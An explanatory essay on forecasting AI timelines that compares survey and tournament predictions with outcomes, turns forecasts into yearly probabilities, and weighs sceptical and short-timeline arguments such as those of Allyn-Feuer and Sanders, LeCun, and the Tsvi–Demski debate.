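The forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about the same issue. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that those who expected advanced AI early pointed to impressive recent progress, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, while the AI experts gave 9%.

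Doubt about our own reasoning should also extend to the prior. Suppose someone puts a claim at 1 in 1,000 but allows a 10% chance that she has chosen the wrong reference class and that the right one would give 10%. Her overall prior is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1%.

Evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 would now raise the probability to 18% instead of 2%. The ceiling limits how far the evidence can move the forecast, but a very low prior is only as reliable as the argument for it.

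### How recent forecasts turned out

If people who follow AI tended to exaggerate its progress, their forecasts should have been too high. The 2025 AI Digest survey is a good test because its 421 participants were unusually likely to exaggerate. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

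| Question | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; expert level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
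| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which even from that rate would have given at most about $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. On Cybench, some participants reasonably considered companies' incentives but overestimated how reluctant they would be to report high scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous.

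The tournament's forecasters were even slower to anticipate AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave the results in the four tests a probability of just under 10%, and AI experts gave them about 25%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

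The institute's more recent panels made the same kind of error. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

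The spring 2026 panel expected a slowdown. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would have required the 80% time horizon to double about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which there was an even chance of reaching eight hours, which means that just over one more doubling would take three years or more. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028. Median answers to separate questions needn't be consistent, but the experts' answers suggest that many of them expected the trend to continue for a few months and then nearly stop.

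Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were about right. In 2016, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that people who extend trend lines had expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems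 statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a contest that summer in which AI and people forecast at the same time. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be significant, whereas the professionals had won clearly a year earlier.

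Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions from a contest that began in 2019. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing and the number of publications. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

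So forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores and revenue would grow, and have sometimes overestimated how quickly society would respond. This is a reason to expect higher test scores than the typical expert does, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, because we can't yet tell from people's short-term accuracy whose long-term views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

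The panel members changed their forecasts only slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A small change is defensible, since test scores are better evidence of the pace of progress than of its effects 14 years later. It would be too small for anyone who had doubted those effects because they expected AI to improve slowly.

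This record is not a reason to move every new forecast earlier. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed both of his mistakes, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Someone who moved his latest dates earlier because his old ones were too late would be counting the same gains twice.

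## What yearly chances do today's forecasts imply, and why do they differ?

Forecasters who have seen the same gains still disagree widely about what comes next. The forecasts from 2026 imply yearly chances from about 2% to about 60%, and a well-known sceptical paper from 2023 implies 0.02%. These numbers differ partly because the forecasts are about different events.

### From dates to yearly chances

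In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. Here AGI meant a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and over 24 years the yearly hazard is

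1 − (1 − 0.4)^(1/24) ≈ 2.1%.

On these figures, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, although "2050" is easily misread as an even chance by that year. The experts also gave a quarter of their conditional probability to the years before 2039 and another quarter to those after 2065. This implies a hazard of 1.7% a year until 2039, about 2.6% from then until 2065, and 2.0% for the rest of the century. The typical expert therefore sees no special decade, and the hazard is lowest in the years just ahead.

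In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic made a very different forecast. He gave a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of 2027, about 30 percentage points fall in 2028. There is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened before 2028, so the hazard for that year is 30/70, or about 43%. From the forecast to the end of 2027, the hazard is about 20% a year.

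The newest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It also forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

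The table adds two older sources. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. For sources that give only a median date, the figures in the last column are based on a constant hazard.

| Forecast | Event | Chance or median date | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, if nobody slows it down | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
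| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | 20%, then 43% in 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on other tests | Median October 2032 | 11% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI is as important as agriculture was, or more so | 35% by 2040 | 2.9% |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 40% by 2047 | 2.4% |
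| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 40% by 2050 | 2.1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 2.6%, then 2.9% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 0.75% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, partly because the events differ. Clark's event could happen inside one company while everyone else's work goes on as before. After someone builds AGI, the institute's panel might take years to agree that it exists. The forecasts' conditions also affect the comparison. If there were a 25% chance (an invented figure) that governments or companies slowed AI enough to rule out the first event before 2028, Lifland and colleagues' range would fall to between 26% and 49%.

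The last two rows show that wording alone can change a forecast a lot, so neither figure on its own represents "what AI researchers think." Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could surely take over every occupation, so the second event should come no later than the first. Yet the survey's median date for the second is 69 years later, and its yearly chance is about a quarter as high.

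The row about agriculture comes closest to the arrival claim. The experts gave a 24% chance that AI in 2040 would rank with agriculture and another 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Their chance of AGI by then is only a little over 20%. Some of them may expect enormous effects without AGI, but the 35% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the AGI figure combines two medians.

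### Three updates in one year

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so we can see what changes them. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming.

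New measurements caused only part of this change. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every 4 months, going from one year to three takes just over six months, so roughly a third of the change came from his new opinion about the horizon required.

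Forecast timelines shortened only slightly in August. METR then published its report on Anthropic, from which Eli Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone must be speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

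They tried several ways of extending the new trend. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much research its models do gave late 2027, and its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence because most of the methods use data from one company, and an error in METR's or Anthropic's figures would affect several of them.

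The group's own model gave the earliest date, with a median of February 2027. This estimate used only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. These runs were rare and had unusual settings, so they may be unreliable if the model was wrong about something else. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later because growth from May to November was less steep. The group investigated why its model had failed to predict the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion.

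Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He barely changed his forecast after METR's report because he already believed the companies' claims about their own pace. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to an earlier post by Mowshowitz.

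### Why the effects may take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve quickly but deny that the world will change at the same pace. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing better methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and institutions change how they work. Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and jobs around many small motors, which took about forty years.

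Electricity was a "normal" technology too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant here. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the speed claim and still hold that no single decade will contain most of AI's effects. They add that mistakes have serious consequences in fields such as medicine, so people there have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

The evidence since then is mixed. Revenue from frontier AI has grown several-fold a year, much faster than a forty-year transition would suggest, but AI has had no large effect on employment or output. The argument is weakest where AI companies use their own models. Anthropic can give its researchers a new model on the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a poor reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive early, although it is a good reason to doubt an early transformation of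 the economy.

### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that children learn by seeing things that text describes badly, such as how objects move and fall. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes take in two megabytes a second, that comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text that a large language model learns from. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn to predict the physical world and use those predictions to plan.

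His other argument is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an *e* of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. But reasoning models now solve hard problems with far longer chains of thought, so they must be able to notice and correct many of their errors, which weakens this second argument. The argument about data is harder to dismiss, but it matters most for robots, and both the institute's definition of AGI and Lifland and colleagues' event exclude physical work.

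In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the narrower objection that a language model doesn't keep what it learns on the job, whereas a new employee becomes useful over months by learning from mistakes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections in its network, and that training it on something new tends to overwrite what was there, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The human brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while another region learns slowly.

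Patel thought this problem would take years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Patel, one of the best-known sceptics of imminent AGI, still gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. From mid-2025, that is about 9% a year, four times the rate that the forecasts of the institute's experts imply for AGI. He also thought this decade was special, because the yearly chance would fall afterwards, when computing could no longer grow so fast. According to Zvi, he too has moved his forecast earlier since METR's report.

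### Ten steps and a product of 0.4%

The most precise case against early AGI divides the problem into parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Ted Sanders worked on AI at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer did so at the drug company GSK, so neither was hostile to the field. They required AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They then estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

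| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
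| Economic depressions don't stop it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The usual objection is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection and reply that multiplying the chances is valid if every step is necessary and each chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

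That is correct, but the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. The average chance for each step is 60%, and multiplying ten of those together gives 0.6%. But the true chance of all ten succeeding is half of 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, because nearly all the successes happen when AGI is easy. Someone who sees the first step succeed should raise the chance of the second from 60% to 75%, and keep raising the chances of later steps towards 90% as more succeed.

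Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust their figures in this way, sometimes downwards. For example, they thought that AGI would make war more likely because countries without it might fear losing their wealth and power. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgment. For the technical steps, it depends mainly on how much early AI would help with later steps. They doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, since chips are approaching physical limits.

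Their hardware forecast has held up. They expected chips to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient in 15 years, and Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year comes to 156-fold. Their 16% also depends on the brain performing 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would make computers about 100,000 times too expensive. Erdil, by contrast, thinks computers can already match estimates of the brain's power. Better algorithms could close even a 100,000-fold gap in 10 to 11 years if they cut the cost of running AGI to a third each year, the rate at which the computing needed for a given performance has fallen.

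None of the other steps has failed so far. Sales of AI chips have kept growing fast, so no war or depression has stopped them. The risk of deliberate delay looks more serious than in 2023, now that OpenAI has twice paused training. But even if we treat the first three steps as certain, the remaining seven together have only a 10% chance of succeeding. If those seven figures are right, even cheap AI that can do every kind of work probably won't transform the economy by 2043. Much of the disagreement between this paper and the AI Futures Project is therefore about robots, factories and politics, which a forecast about white-collar work can mostly leave out.

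### Can researchers retry until something works?

In the 2025 debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi (who posts as TsviBT) and the AI researcher Abram Demski agreed about what AI does badly but disagreed about when that would change. According to Tsvi, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029, or roughly 14% a year. Tsvi doubted that anyone could justify such confidence.

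In Demski's rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if this progress stopped just at the human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

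He then argued that companies had already raised that limit twice. When people rate a model's answers, the model can learn to give answers as good as people can recognise, even if they couldn't have written them. When a computer checks the answers, nobody needs to recognise a good one. He expected more such changes because there had been two in under four years.

Tsvi's main objection is that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few of them. He points out that a child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and only later learns the word for it, whereas language models mostly take over concepts that people already have. Their success at a growing number of familiar tasks would then be weak evidence that they can do new ones. He says people with short timelines have mostly failed to justify inferring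 one from the other.

Demski agreed that models did badly when he asked them to apply mathematics in new ways, and that their proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error. With each new version, the errors only became harder to spot. But he thought these faults could be fixed. Researchers in one competition had trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person encounters, so models may not always need vast amounts of text.

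Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole, because even if Demski had an answer to every flaw that Tsvi named, there would be others nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers can keep trying after a failed experiment until they succeed. They also don't have to fix every flaw themselves, because AI that is good enough at research could take over. The point about repeated attempts is also a reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, since the chance of passing a step rises with every attempt, although a fixed deadline still limits the number of attempts.

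The mathematical results of 2026 support Demski's view on proofs, at least where computers or experts can check them. They are weaker evidence on Tsvi's main point, because solving a problem someone else posed doesn't require inventing a new concept. Demski also acknowledged that his views were unstable. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Tsvi, and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo.

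### What remains when the events match

The forecasts' use of different events can't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both forecast AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work, with Lifland and colleagues setting the higher standard, yet their yearly chances differ by a factor of 15 to 28. The experts answered six months earlier and had to allow for slowdowns and for the time the panel would need to agree, but these differences seem too small to explain a factor of 15.

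A larger part of the difference probably comes from what forecasters compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, so they expect decades of adjustment and treat a fast year as one step in a long process. The AI Futures Project compares AI mainly with AI's own recent past and extends that trend.

The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. Davidson's rose more than fourfold when he counted computing instead of years, but either way he started from the long record of failure. The AI Futures Project instead measures how far AI still has to go. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they became dissatisfied with using time horizons for this because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers, and they estimate how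 long the gain takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. On this scale the goal can be only a few doublings away, and the failures since 1956 hardly affect the forecast.

Forecasters also weigh recent gains differently. Naam distrusts the time-horizon trend, while Lifland and colleagues moved a median forecast by three years in response to a single report.

By the end of 2027, fast progress would be stronger evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecast than slow progress would be for the experts'. Suppose both had forecast the same event, and the AI Futures Project gave it a 50% chance by then while the experts gave it 2%. If the event happened, it would favour the AI Futures Project by a Bayes factor of 25. If it didn't, that would favour the experts by a factor of only about 2, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should still give the faster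 forecast a weight of about one third.
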